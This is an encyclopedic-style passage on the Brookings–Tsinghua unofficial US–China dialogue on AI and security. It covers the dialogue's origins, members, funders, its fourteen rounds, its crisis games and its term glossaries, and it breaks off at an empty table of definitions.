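# The Brookings–Tsinghua unofficial dialogue on AI and national security: origins and format

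## How the dialogue began and what it was meant to do

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a series of unofficial meetings at which American and Chinese experts discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, military decisions and national security more broadly. Its hosts are the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two teams first met in October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. CISS's title for the series uses "international security" instead of Brookings's "national security".

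Brookings is a private policy research institute, and its Foreign Policy program runs the American side. John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, was president of Brookings when the talks began.

CISS is a research center at Tsinghua, one of China's leading universities. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the center began working on AI and security in 2018. CISS also organizes the World Peace Forum, a non-governmental security conference that Tsinghua has hosted since 2012, according to CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum*.

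Diplomats classify talks by who takes part, and official talks between governments are called Track I. The United States and China held their first Track I meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, more than four years after the Brookings and CISS teams had started. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings's China center, later called the effort "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026), because the two governments had arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

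*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) noted in September 2026 that the two governments had not held an official meeting on AI for more than two years. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in May to resume talks. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents' September summit, but the summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

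Track II means talks between experts and former officials. IAPS, a research institute on AI policy, describes "track 1.5" as unofficial talks with some government officials present. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, a member of the American team who has also worked in government, gave two reasons for holding Track II talks. Experts can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability", and officials don't have a hundred hours to spend on one subject. Xiao and Zhu add that unofficial channels can stay open when official ones are blocked. The drawback is that the talks don't bind either government, so both may ignore whatever the experts agree on.

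### Three accounts of the origin

In January 2025 the dialogue's members held a public webinar about their work, and three people who helped start the dialogue each explained how it began. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) is an automated transcript of the webinar and is full of errors, so names and phrases in it need checking against other sources.

Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, whom Hass introduced as one of the key drivers behind the dialogue, said it began in "2018 or so". Deep learning had produced some startling successes by then. The best known was AlphaGo, a program that beat the strongest human players of Go, a board game that many people had expected to be among the last at which machines would beat humans. If AI could improve that fast, its use in high-risk fields such as war looked much closer. People in Washington and Beijing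 were talking about an AI arms race, but the two countries had very little trust in each other and communicated little, least of all on this subject. Meserole described the dialogue as an attempt to give them a way to discuss it.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave a more concrete account. In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, with experts from several countries. Afterwards Brookings approached a former vice foreign minister who chaired the center and asked whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. The transcript gives the name as "the matter of when", which is almost certainly an error for "Madam Fu Ying", since only she fits the description.

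Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the talks, traced them to a conversation he had in the middle or late part of the decade, when he warned "a very senior leader" of an unrestrained arms race more dangerous than the nuclear one.

CISS (2019) confirms the setting of Xiao's account, a session in Beijing on 9 July 2019 moderated by Fu Ying. One of the speakers was Tom Stefanick, a visiting researcher at Brookings, who thought AI was unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future. A readout from CISS (2020) later lists him among the project's members. His presence at the session makes an approach afterwards plausible, although CISS's report of the day does not mention one.

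Both hosts date the dialogue to October 2019. Meserole gives an earlier date, but he was speaking loosely and was probably describing the mood in which the idea took shape. Interest on the Chinese side also goes back that far. Three panels at the July 2018 World Peace Forum dealt with AI, and Fu Ying was among the chairs, according to EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* (2018).

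Forrest's account is the hardest to confirm. Neither Minderoo Foundation's *Genie in a bottle* nor Caporn's *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use* dates his involvement to before 2019 or names the senior leader. The transcript does not give the leader's country, but it does contain one possible link to Xiao's account. Xiao seems to credit the July 2019 session to the support of "our foundation", and a little later "Minderoo" is transcribed as "me their". If "our" is also a mishearing of "Minderoo", then Forrest's money had reached CISS before Brookings approached it, and the funder's conversation and the institutes' conversation were part of the same process. This is a guess, because CISS names no funder in its 2019 report of the session.

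Xiao and Zhu give a fourth version, in which Fu Ying and Allen initiated the project, though they mistakenly call Allen an admiral. Their version need not conflict with the others, since the heads of two institutions can initiate something that a colleague proposed and a donor encouraged. Nobody has documented the order of events before July 2019, including who at Brookings first had the idea and whether Forrest's conversation had anything to do with it.

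### The first round and its goals

Fu Ying and Allen led the two sides in the first round, a one-day meeting in Beijing. A later readout by CISS (2020) gives the date as 23 October 2019. Huang (2020) reports in *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* that the scholars divided into groups to work on particular issues and exchanged the results before the second round, in Munich the following February. Little else about the first meeting is public, because the two sides had agreed to keep the early discussions confidential. Brookings' later commentary, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, describes the teams as meeting in "neutral countries", which is true of later in-person meetings but not of the Beijing meeting.

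The founders set out their aims in December 2020 in a pair of essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), written separately and with different emphases. Allen said both sides had agreed from the outset that the main purpose of the talks was to better understand how each side makes decisions about AI-enabled weapons systems, meaning weapons or military platforms that rely on AI for some of their functions. Finding common norms was a secondary aim, to be pursued only "if possible".

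Fu Ying wrote more about limits. She considered a total ban on AI weapons out of reach and militarization "all but inevitable", so she favored holding such weapons to existing international law and agreeing on what should be off-limits to them. Her position was modest for the time, when many campaigners wanted to outlaw machines that choose and kill human targets.

At the Brookings webinar, Xiao said the Chinese team had originally hoped to open a channel of communication, build mutual understanding and trust, and reduce misunderstandings. The Americans have used the word "trust" more carefully. Meserole described a high-trust setting among the experts within a low-trust relationship between their countries. Edelman has said that the talks rest on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other. This difference matters for judging the dialogue, because the two teams of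 experts can come to trust one another without their governments doing so.

Allen's first goal was also harder for the American side to reach than for the Chinese side. By 2025 the United States had published policies on military AI, but Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed crisis scenarios for the talks, told the webinar that the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

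The founders wanted to move quickly because, Allen argued, states accept limits on a weapon much more easily before they have paid for it and written it into their war plans. Serious debate over cybersecurity had started only after the networks had been built and people had begun to exploit them. Fu Ying likewise said at the December 2020 session that CISS organized that agreement on governing nuclear weapons had come too late, after they had already put everyone in danger. In 2020 Allen described most AI-enabled weapons as immature and not widely deployed. By the 2025 webinar, Forrest was citing Gaza and Ukraine as places where the harm was clearly visible.

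### Why talking was supposed to lower the risk

These goals are based on an old idea from the study of international relations, the security dilemma. One state arms itself because it feels unsafe. Its rival cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defense or attack, so it arms too, and the first state feels less safe than before. Allen thought this was already happening with AI, and Meserole feared it could end in a conflict that neither side had wanted.

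Meserole also argued from a problem specific to AI systems, which fail in ways their makers do not expect. Suppose American planners are deciding whether to spend another year testing a system that picks out targets. If they believe the Chinese military does not know or care about these failures, they will expect it to field its own system at once. Testing would then seem to give China a year's lead, so the planners are tempted to skip it. Chinese planners who believe the same of the Americans will skip theirs, and both countries end up with weapons that are less reliable than either would have chosen.

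An AI weapon fielded after shortcuts in testing could start a fight by making a mistake near the other side's forces. Allen noted that AI systems act fast enough to escalate a conflict rapidly. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao wrote that the other government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. It might then assume the worst and respond in kind.

Communication is supposed to break this chain early. In the first rounds, each team wrote down its understanding of how AI fails and sent it to the other. Meserole said that people who wanted to rush could then no longer argue that being careful at home was pointless because the other side didn't understand the technology.

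How much this achieves depends on what the two militaries want. If each would rather build carefully so long as the other does too, then false beliefs about the other's carelessness are the main obstacle, and correcting them should help a good deal. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. But a military that wants to be first whatever its rival does might cut its own testing short even if it knows the other side understands the dangers. A military can also understand a danger without spending money to prevent it, and a memo from a professor is evidence only of understanding. The participants in the dialogue do not decide what gets built, and Schneider told the webinar audience that none of them could speak directly for either side's military.

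When someone asked whether an arms race was inevitable, Meserole said he expected both countries to keep investing. He hoped each would have a better idea of what the other was doing and why.

### From two powers to many

Meserole said the dialogue began with only two countries because norms on nuclear weapons had emerged first between two powers and then "percolated out" to the rest of the world, so he thought the best place to start on AI was with the two countries investing most in it. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu draws on the same history, writing that years of scholarly debate and US–Soviet negotiation led to arms control, ways of verifying it, and a wider consensus among major powers that they must avoid nuclear war.

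The history only partly supports Meserole's account. The multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first US–Soviet agreements limiting strategic arms. But Washington and Moscow had drafted much of the treaty together, which supports a weaker version of his claim, that agreement between the two strongest powers gives other countries something to join.

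The larger problem is that AI differs from nuclear weapons, and Meserole himself called the two cases very dissimilar in many ways. One difference, as Edelman observed on the Brookings podcast, is that AI is largely an invention of private companies, with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. The two governments that held most of the world's nuclear warheads could settle a lot between themselves, but two governments that agree on AI still have to deal with companies, other states, and anyone who can get hold of a capable model.

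AI is also harder to check than physical weapons. Fu, summarizing a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, notes that physical weapons leave traces of their manufacture, while people can develop and run an AI program wherever there is a networked computer. At the webinar, Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, used cyberspace as an example of norms that nobody can verify. He said states agreed on responsible behavior there and then accused one another of breaking the rules.

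Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, has nonetheless proposed the route that Meserole had in mind. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun suggests that China and the United States ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024, that humans must control nuclear weapons. The proposal is sensible, but this principle is unusually easy to extend because only a handful of states have nuclear weapons. A rule about AI in drones or cyberattacks would need far more signatories, and non-state actors could also break it.

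## Who takes part, who pays, how often it meets and what stays private

The dialogue still has only two teams, one American and one Chinese, though some members hope that other countries will adopt whatever they agree on. Attendance has roughly doubled. CISS counted more than 20 people from the two sides at an online meeting in October 2021 and more than 30 the following April (CISS, 2022). The count stayed at "more than 30" for several years, then passed 40 in Munich in February 2026 (CISS, 2026).

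Xiao Qian told the Brookings webinar that CISS draws on a pool of apparently 20 to 30 Chinese experts (the transcript is garbled here). They can't all attend every round, but they contribute in other ways and meet among themselves. CISS (2023) described its sixth seminar for these experts, where they reviewed the dialogue's first seven rounds 19 days before the eighth.

CISS has published the names of its team at least twice. Huang listed seven people in February 2020. CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue lists 17 and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Only three people appear on both lists. Colin Kahl, the current head of the American team, told the webinar that the dialogue had brought together "consistent teams", which describes a core of regulars more than the whole group. Most of the 17 are scholars of international relations, security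 or law. The clearest exception is Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory for human–computer interaction and has been on the team since at least the second round.

No equivalent list of the Americans seems to be public. The short summaries CISS publishes after meetings list only those who chaired a session or gave a talk. Besides the people from Brookings, the Americans listed include Schneider and Edelman, who directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

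### Who leads the teams

For the first few years, each side had a senior figure and a project lead under them. Fu Ying and John Allen were the senior figures, and they were still giving the opening remarks in April 2022. Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, led the Chinese team's work in 2020. By October 2021, Zhu Qichao of China's National University of Defense Technology had taken over from Li, and Ryan Hass was the American project lead.

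Allen resigned as president of Brookings in June 2022, and Brookings' *2022 Annual Report* (2022) described "a year of transition" in its leadership. Kahl left his post as the Biden administration's under secretary of defense for policy in July 2023. He addressed the eighth round, in Milan, two months later and has led the Americans since. The name of the American leader at the seventh round is not public.

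The Chinese succession is harder to follow. Zhu gave closing remarks with Chris Meserole in Milan, but later readouts don't name a Chinese project lead. CISS's managers have taken the visible roles instead. Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, closed the tenth round with Kahl, and Xiao Qian did so at the eleventh. Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke alongside Kahl at the thirteenth, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Neither Fu Ying nor Zhu is on the 2024 team list. Zhu may have left, or he may be one of the members who asked CISS not to name them.

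### Members with ties to the state

On the Brookings podcast, Hass described Track II dialogues as meetings of former officials and experts "that don't have a government affiliation", but several members of this dialogue do not fit that description.

Zhu is the clearest case because the Chinese military runs his university. The 2020 team also included two senior engineers from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes radar and other military electronics. Liu Chong, who chaired a session in 2022, works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. On the American side, CISS (2024) lists Jackie Kerr as a chair of the session on terminology in Bali. Kerr is a researcher at the US National Defense University, which the Defense Department runs. Kahl does fit Hass's description, as do two retired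 senior colonels on the Chinese list, both formerly of China's National Defense University.

The dialogue is unofficial in the sense that its members can't commit their governments to anything, whoever employs them. If serving policymakers also attended, the talks would be closer to what IAPS calls track 1.5. Outsiders can't rule this out, because CISS has not named everyone on its team, but none of the members it has named was a policymaker at the time.

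The ties to the military are probably useful. A researcher at a military university can tell military colleagues who may never meet a Tsinghua professor what the other side thinks about AI failures. But someone who works for an army is unlikely to criticize its plans in front of foreigners. American members who want to know how Chinese officers really see a problem may get the official position from Zhu and a franker answer from a civilian who knows less.

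The involvement of companies is the other complication. Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security at the American AI developer Anthropic, chaired the session on military scenarios in Milan, according to CISS (2023). In Bali he spoke about the prospects of AI companies in the two countries. The Chinese speaker on that subject was Lu Chuanying, a scholar at a Shanghai research institute. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, which leading American AI companies set up to work on safety.

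No Chinese developer of advanced AI models appears on either published list of the Chinese team. This mattered less when the talks were about weapons, which armies buy and control. But the teams now spend much of their time on the dangers of advanced AI in general, and companies build those systems in both countries. Anthropic, an American company, can explain in the talks what it would or would not be willing to do, although it competes with Chinese firms and so is not a disinterested expert. As far as the public lists show, the scholars on the Chinese team have to guess what Chinese companies would be willing to do.

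### Who pays

Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the dialogue. Gardels listed them as sponsors alongside the two hosts in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* in December 2020. Berggruen, a think tank based in Los Angeles, publishes *Noema*, the magazine that carried the dialogue's first public arguments, essays in which Allen and Fu Ying set out their aims. Gardels co-founded the institute and edits the magazine.

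The Geraldton Guardian, a newspaper in Western Australia, reported Andrew Forrest as saying that his foundation, Minderoo, had supported the dialogue since 2019. There is no similar date for Berggruen's first payment, but there is evidence that it was a sponsor by the end of 2020.

It is unclear whether Berggruen still pays. Brookings credited both Berggruen and Minderoo in April 2024, but the sentence covered the previous five years, so Berggruen's money could have stopped well before then. CISS named only Minderoo in Milan in September 2023 and in Bali in June 2024. At the January 2025 webinar, Kahl said the dialogue "would not be possible" without Minderoo and did not mention Berggruen. Minderoo has most likely become the main or only outside funder, although neither Berggruen nor the hosts have announced a change.

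The amounts are not public. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Minderoo among donors that gave between $1 million and $2 million from July 2024 to June 2025. That range covers everything Minderoo gave Brookings that year, and Brookings does not say how much went to the dialogue, which held two rounds in the period. It excludes anything Minderoo may have paid directly to Tsinghua. Brookings (2026) does not list Minderoo among donors of $1 million or more for the second half of 2025.

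Brookings says in the same list that it does not accept anonymous gifts from governments or corporations, so a government could not have paid for the American side through such a gift without breaking that rule. CISS's readouts contain no figures. Tsinghua is a state university, so the Chinese government presumably pays some of the cost indirectly, through salaries and offices.

Forrest has his own policy aim, which he sums up as "no harm to citizens". Minderoo Foundation quotes him calling this the mantra behind its work on AI. At the webinar he argued that AI should allow armies to spare civilians and target decision-makers instead. He thought leaders who expected to be hit first would be slower to start an all-out war, much as nuclear weapons have made them more careful.

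The half of the idea that concerns civilians is uncontroversial, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on them. Aiming at leaders is riskier. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a reason to strike early, or to let a machine order the retaliation if nobody is left to do it. The dialogue's members want to prevent both outcomes.

When Kahl introduced Forrest that day, he said that Brookings is committed to its independence and that the speakers' views were their own. The readouts give this some support, since the idea of targeting leaders appears in none of them. But Minderoo does more than fund the dialogue. CISS listed it as a co-host in Milan, and in September 2025 Minderoo invited members of the dialogue to New York to brief officials from the United States, Britain, Kenya, Denmark and other countries (CISS, 2025). Forrest also has a business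 interest in calm relations with Beijing, because he is executive chairman of Fortescue, an iron ore producer that sells most of its ore to China. Minderoo's role gives him a say in where the members appear and who hears them, but none of this shows that he picks the topics or edits the findings.

### Fourteen rounds in just over six years

Most of the dates and subjects below come from CISS, which has reported on the meetings far more regularly than Brookings has.

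| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | Choosing issues for joint study |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | Off-limits areas for AI weapons, human supervision, training data |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 (later readouts give 31 October) | Online | Limits on AI weapons, crisis management |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | Not known |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Definitions, five short crisis scenarios |
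| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Lethal autonomous weapons, testing standards |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Not known | Creation of a working group on terminology |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Terminology, military scenarios |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | 23 terms, crisis simulation, official US–China talks |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI, disinformation |
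| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Levels of AI risk, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological risks |

"Loss of control" in the last two rows means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase reflects a change in the agenda. Until 2022 the teams talked mostly about weapons, but since the Venice round (CISS, 2024) they have spent much more time on dangers that advanced AI could pose whether or not a military is using it.

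CISS posted its account of the third round on 30 October 2020 and dated the meeting to 26 and 27 October, Beijing time. Its readouts from 2021 and 2022 give 31 October instead. The earlier dates are more believable because CISS posted that account before 31 October.

The seventh round is the only one without a known date or place. CISS reported in August 2023 that seven rounds had taken place and that the seventh had created the working group on terminology, which first met on 10 August. The 2024 interim report counts the terms each side had proposed "as of February 2023". If that date is right, the seventh round had probably taken place by then. But the working group had not yet met in February 2023, and the report's next sentence is about February 2024, so the year may be a mistake.

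The first fourteen rounds were a little under six months apart on average, but the gaps vary a lot. The teams met four times in just over a year between Milan and Venice, and less than three months separated Dubai from the latest Munich round. Nine months passed between the twelfth and thirteenth rounds. Nearly 18 months passed between the sixth and eighth, so at least one of the gaps on either side of the seventh lasted almost nine months or more.

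Xiao told the webinar that new sanctions made it harder to hold talks. The dialogue's busiest year is consistent with this, since it included the November 2023 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to start official talks on AI and the Geneva meeting that followed. The long gap before Milan came when relations were bad, but it also included Allen's departure and the last months of China's pandemic travel restrictions, and neither host has said which of these mattered. Relations were also poor in 2021 and into 2022, yet the online rounds were held about every six months, so politics seems to affect the timing but not determine it.

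The pandemic moved the dialogue online but had less effect on how often it met. Some of the Chinese scholars had already joined the Munich round in February 2020 by video, and the next in-person round whose location is known was in Milan, three and a half years later. Meserole thought the group was lucky to have met face to face before it had to go online. He called dinners and side conversations, which video calls don't provide, "incredibly powerful" for building trust.

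Four of the rounds took place in Munich, each in February, the month of the Munich Security Conference. Officials and experts from both countries already travel to that conference, so Munich is a convenient place to gather 30 people. Kahl calls the locations after Beijing "third countries", which is more accurate than the "neutral countries" in Brookings' commentary. Germany and Italy, which have hosted six rounds between them, are military allies of the United States.

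Xiao and colleagues still counted 14 rounds in June 2026, and neither host appears to have announced a fifteenth since. If there has been none, the gap had reached almost ten months by early December 2026, longer than any previous gap between rounds with known dates. Contact has continued in other forms. Minderoo Foundation's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* describes a separate meeting that Minderoo and Tsinghua held in Shanghai in mid-2026 for scientists, business leaders and serving officials from the United States, China and elsewhere.

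### What stayed private

Meserole said in the webinar that the members had "very explicitly" agreed not to be public at the start. He said people could speak more freely when they knew the setting was informal and private. He recalled that the group published nothing for a few years.

Meserole remembers the intention correctly but gets the timing wrong. Huang's account of the second round appeared on CISS's website on 15 February 2020, the day after the meeting and less than four months after the first round. It named the leaders and the Chinese team, listed the topics and gave some general points on which the scholars agreed. CISS published a similar account of the third round that October. The hosts held back the fuller findings until 18 December 2020, when they presented preliminary results at a forum at Tsinghua. Meserole may have been thinking of joint publications, which did take years.

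The existence of the talks was therefore never much of a secret, but the members kept private the memos they exchanged, who argued what, and where the discussion went badly. Most of this is still private. CISS's readouts describe agreement in some detail and hardly mention disagreement, so they give a rosier picture of the talks than the participants had. Hass was more candid on the podcast in 2026, saying that at some meetings it had felt as if the teams were making no progress.

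The hosts never say in their accounts that the meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The readouts attribute most opinions to "experts", as they might under that rule. But they also name speakers and session chairs, and CISS has published a list of its team, so the members seem to have worked out their own arrangement.

At the fifth round, in October 2021, some members said the project's research needed to reach the public. Six months later the two teams agreed to release their results "in due course", and in Milan in 2023 they promised a report on their joint research, again "in due course". The first large release came in 2024, with the interim report and Brookings' commentary in April and a glossary of AI terms in August. Members then became more visible, holding the public webinar in January 2025. Some members from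 both delegations also wrote a paper together, Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*. In 2026 Edelman and Xiao appeared on stage together at a United Nations conference in Geneva.

The timing fits one of the reasons Brookings gave for secrecy. According to its April 2024 commentary, the teams worked discreetly partly to help the two governments become confident enough to talk directly about these subjects. By then the governments were weeks away from doing so in Geneva, so that reason for secrecy had weakened.

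Openness also posed less risk to the governments than it might seem, because the "total deniability" that Edelman says they enjoy does not depend on secrecy. He compared the dialogue to a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity he had taken part in, whose conclusions governments could adopt or disregard. Confidentiality protects the participants, who might otherwise have to explain a stray remark to their employers. Their governments can disown a published paper as easily as a private conversation, provided its authors have no official standing. Disowning a paper is harder when an author works for the army's own university, which may be one reason some of the Chinese members still prefer not to be named.

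## How the two teams work: memos, crisis scenarios and a glossary

The talks began with four questions, which John Allen listed in the essays by Fu and Allen. One was whether AI-enabled weapons systems need new limits on what they may attack or where, including "AI-free zones" they would have to stay out of. Another was how human oversight and the legal principle of proportionality could keep a conflict from escalating by accident. A third was whether some data should be off-limits for training weapons, and whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data, for example by fooling a rival's system into mistaking civilian targets for military ones. The fourth was what part the two countries should play in building international norms.

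Vocabulary could quickly become a problem. "Proportionality," for example, has two standard meanings. Fu Ying wrote that force used in self-defense must match the seriousness of the attack. Allen paired proportionality with distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones. When lawyers pair the terms, proportionality normally means a different rule, which prohibits attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the military gain. A strike can satisfy one rule and break the other. Sinking a warship far out at sea in response to a border scuffle may harm no civilians but still be an excessive use of force.

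### Memos on how AI fails

Each host organizes its own team's research, according to CISS. Before the early rounds, the teams also sent each other memos on how they understood particular topics. Chris Meserole told the Brookings webinar that the memos on AI's "failure modes", the ways it goes wrong, were in some respects the most important. They removed an excuse for rushing, which was the belief that the other side didn't know about the dangers.

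The failure of AI systems was probably also an easier subject than the others. In a memo on off-limits targets, a team has to say what its country might give up. It can explain how image recognition breaks down using only technical knowledge, without revealing any military plans. Members could also show a memo to colleagues at home who would never attend a round.

The memos remain private, but the essays by Fu Ying and Allen suggest what worried the teams. Fu feared that attackers might be unable to limit the range of an AI weapon's strikes, and that biased or contaminated data could mislead commanders into moving their forces. She also thought machines' lack of common sense would make it hard for soldiers to work with them. Allen reported that both teams wanted more testing and more research on AI whose decisions people can explain.

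The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Neither team used the scale in the glossaries they published later.

Meserole helped create the dialogue, so he is not a neutral judge of what the memos achieved. Neither host has named a weapons program that slowed down or added tests because of a memo.

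### Playing through a crisis

In October 2021 the teams discussed five vignettes, short hypothetical crises in which AI or autonomous weapons cause a conflict to escalate. Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote many of the scenarios, told the Brookings webinar that even simple ones got people away from their scripts. The first set included nuclear weapons, and she had wondered whether the group was ready for that. She found that people could discuss subjects hypothetically that would otherwise have been too difficult.

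Schneider wrote her vignettes so that readers could not tell which country was China and which was the United States. If a vignette had named the country whose weapon misfired, its citizens in the room would have been tempted to defend it. The two sides took turns supplying the scenarios, and each proposed the dangers that worried it most. Schneider said the differences between their choices were revealing but gave no examples.

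At later in-person rounds, the members played games in mixed teams of Americans and Chinese. According to CISS, Schneider ran a simulation in Bali in 2024 in which groups discussed how to manage a crisis and stop it from escalating. The scenarios have widened beyond the battlefield along with the dialogue's agenda. CISS reported that one exercise in Dubai in November 2025 dealt with threats from non-state actors and another with AI systems that behave inconsistently.

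The hosts do not appear to have published any of the vignettes. CISS wrote in its 2024 interim report that a working group on scenarios would produce a "comprehensive publication", but when Xiao and colleagues described the dialogue's output in June 2026, they mentioned only project reports and terminology reports.

The nearest published example is a game in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which Schneider co-wrote. It concerns an AI-enabled weapon in a fictional 2026 crisis between an American aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese maritime militia vessels. The researchers used the game to compare human players' answers with those of language models, and found considerable overlap. They named the two countries, which Schneider avoided doing in the dialogue.

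The following scenario is invented, in the dialogue's style. Country A has sent uncrewed patrol boats into disputed waters. At night, one of them misidentifies a coast guard vessel from Country B as an attacker and fires without an order from anyone in Country A, killing four people.

The players first act as A's leaders, who have 20 minutes to decide what to do. They can admit a malfunction, but B may not believe them, and the admission would expose a weakness in the whole fleet. They can say nothing until they know more, but B may take their silence as a sign that the attack was deliberate. They can also switch off the other boats, which would leave A's crewed ships less protected.

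The players then move to B's side. They know that an enemy weapon has killed four of their people and that more boats of the same kind are nearby. They have to decide whether to put their automated defenses on alert, knowing that A's boats may treat the alert as preparation for an attack. In the last turn, a second boat changes course toward B's ships, and the players must decide whether to fire on it.

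A game like this can reveal assumptions that would not come up in an ordinary discussion. An American might assume that the boat fired by itself, while a Chinese teammate assumes that an officer approved the shot. They would then read A's apology differently. The players might also find that B would believe an apology only if A shut down its boats in a way that B could observe. The two governments could work out a procedure for that before any real accident.

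But the game can't show what either government would do. The players are mostly scholars, nobody dies if they choose badly, and leaders in a real crisis would not have a colleague from the other country at the table. Hiding the countries' names also removes alliances, old grievances and public anger, which could decide the outcome. The players also know the strike was an accident, which may be the biggest distortion, because B's real leaders would be trying to find out whether it was. In the members' joint Brookings paper, Sun Chenghao writes that scenarios are always incomplete because nobody can foresee every plausible future.

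Schneider said at the Brookings webinar that she wanted to understand the most dangerous futures and find ways to avoid them, not predict what would happen. The games suit that aim, but their emphasis on accidents makes agreement easier because both countries want to avoid a war that neither intended. They might agree much less about a crisis in which one of them had deliberately used AI to gain an advantage.

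Lu Chuanying, who played in the games, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a "human in the loop". He had also come to see that AI could give commanders better information faster but add uncertainty that might lead to escalation. The players' agreement was limited, because it left open what a human in the loop would have to do.

### Two glossaries

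At the round with the five vignettes, the teams also compared their definitions of key military terms. A working group on terminology began meeting in 2023. Xiao Qian told the Brookings webinar that the Chinese team was encouraged by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States), which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Xiao asked why China and the United States couldn't do the same for AI.

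Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in September 2023, saw another advantage. When the two countries found it hard to discuss matters of substance, she said, the experts could still discuss terms. They could also use the definitions to sort out which dangers were new. Many of the AI risks under discussion seemed to her to be familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

According to CISS, the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the teams had reached "joint interpretation" of 25 by the time of the interim report. In February 2024 they discussed the first six: weapons systems, unmanned weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, "autonomy and automation", and human-machine interaction. They went through 23 terms in Bali that June.

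Each side published its own glossary in August 2024. The American experts drew mainly on Defense Department documents and other US government publications for Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese experts based the 26 numbered entries in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) on military reference works, national technical standards and China's statements at the United Nations. Both teams used scholars' definitions where they had no suitable official text.

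CISS also named the 14 members of its glossary group. One of them is Zhu Qichao, the former Chinese project lead, so he was still involved in 2024 even though he isn't on that year's team list.

The teams then turned to the terms used to discuss AI risk. In Munich in February 2025 they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American definition of "existential risk" shows why this was useful. Many writers on AI use the phrase to mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Brookings definition also covers an event that permanently harms a fifth of the world's population, which most people would survive. A Chinese expert who knew only the usual meaning would think the Americans were discussing something much worse.

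Each side added the term "loss of control" on 20 January 2026. The Chinese experts wrote their own definition because they had found no established one in Chinese writing on AI, as they explain in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

Some differences come from the terms each military tends to use. Elsa Kania noted in a 2020 paper for Brookings that Chinese strategists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons". The Chinese terms emphasize a weapon's intelligence rather than its independence from people.

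The term "decision point" could cause a misunderstanding in a real crisis. The Americans use it to mean a time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The closest Chinese concept that CISS could find is the commander's decision itself. If an American officer said that a commander had reached a decision point, a Chinese officer might conclude that it was too late to change the commander's mind.

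### What the definitions would change in practice

The table summarizes how the two teams define three of the most important terms.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
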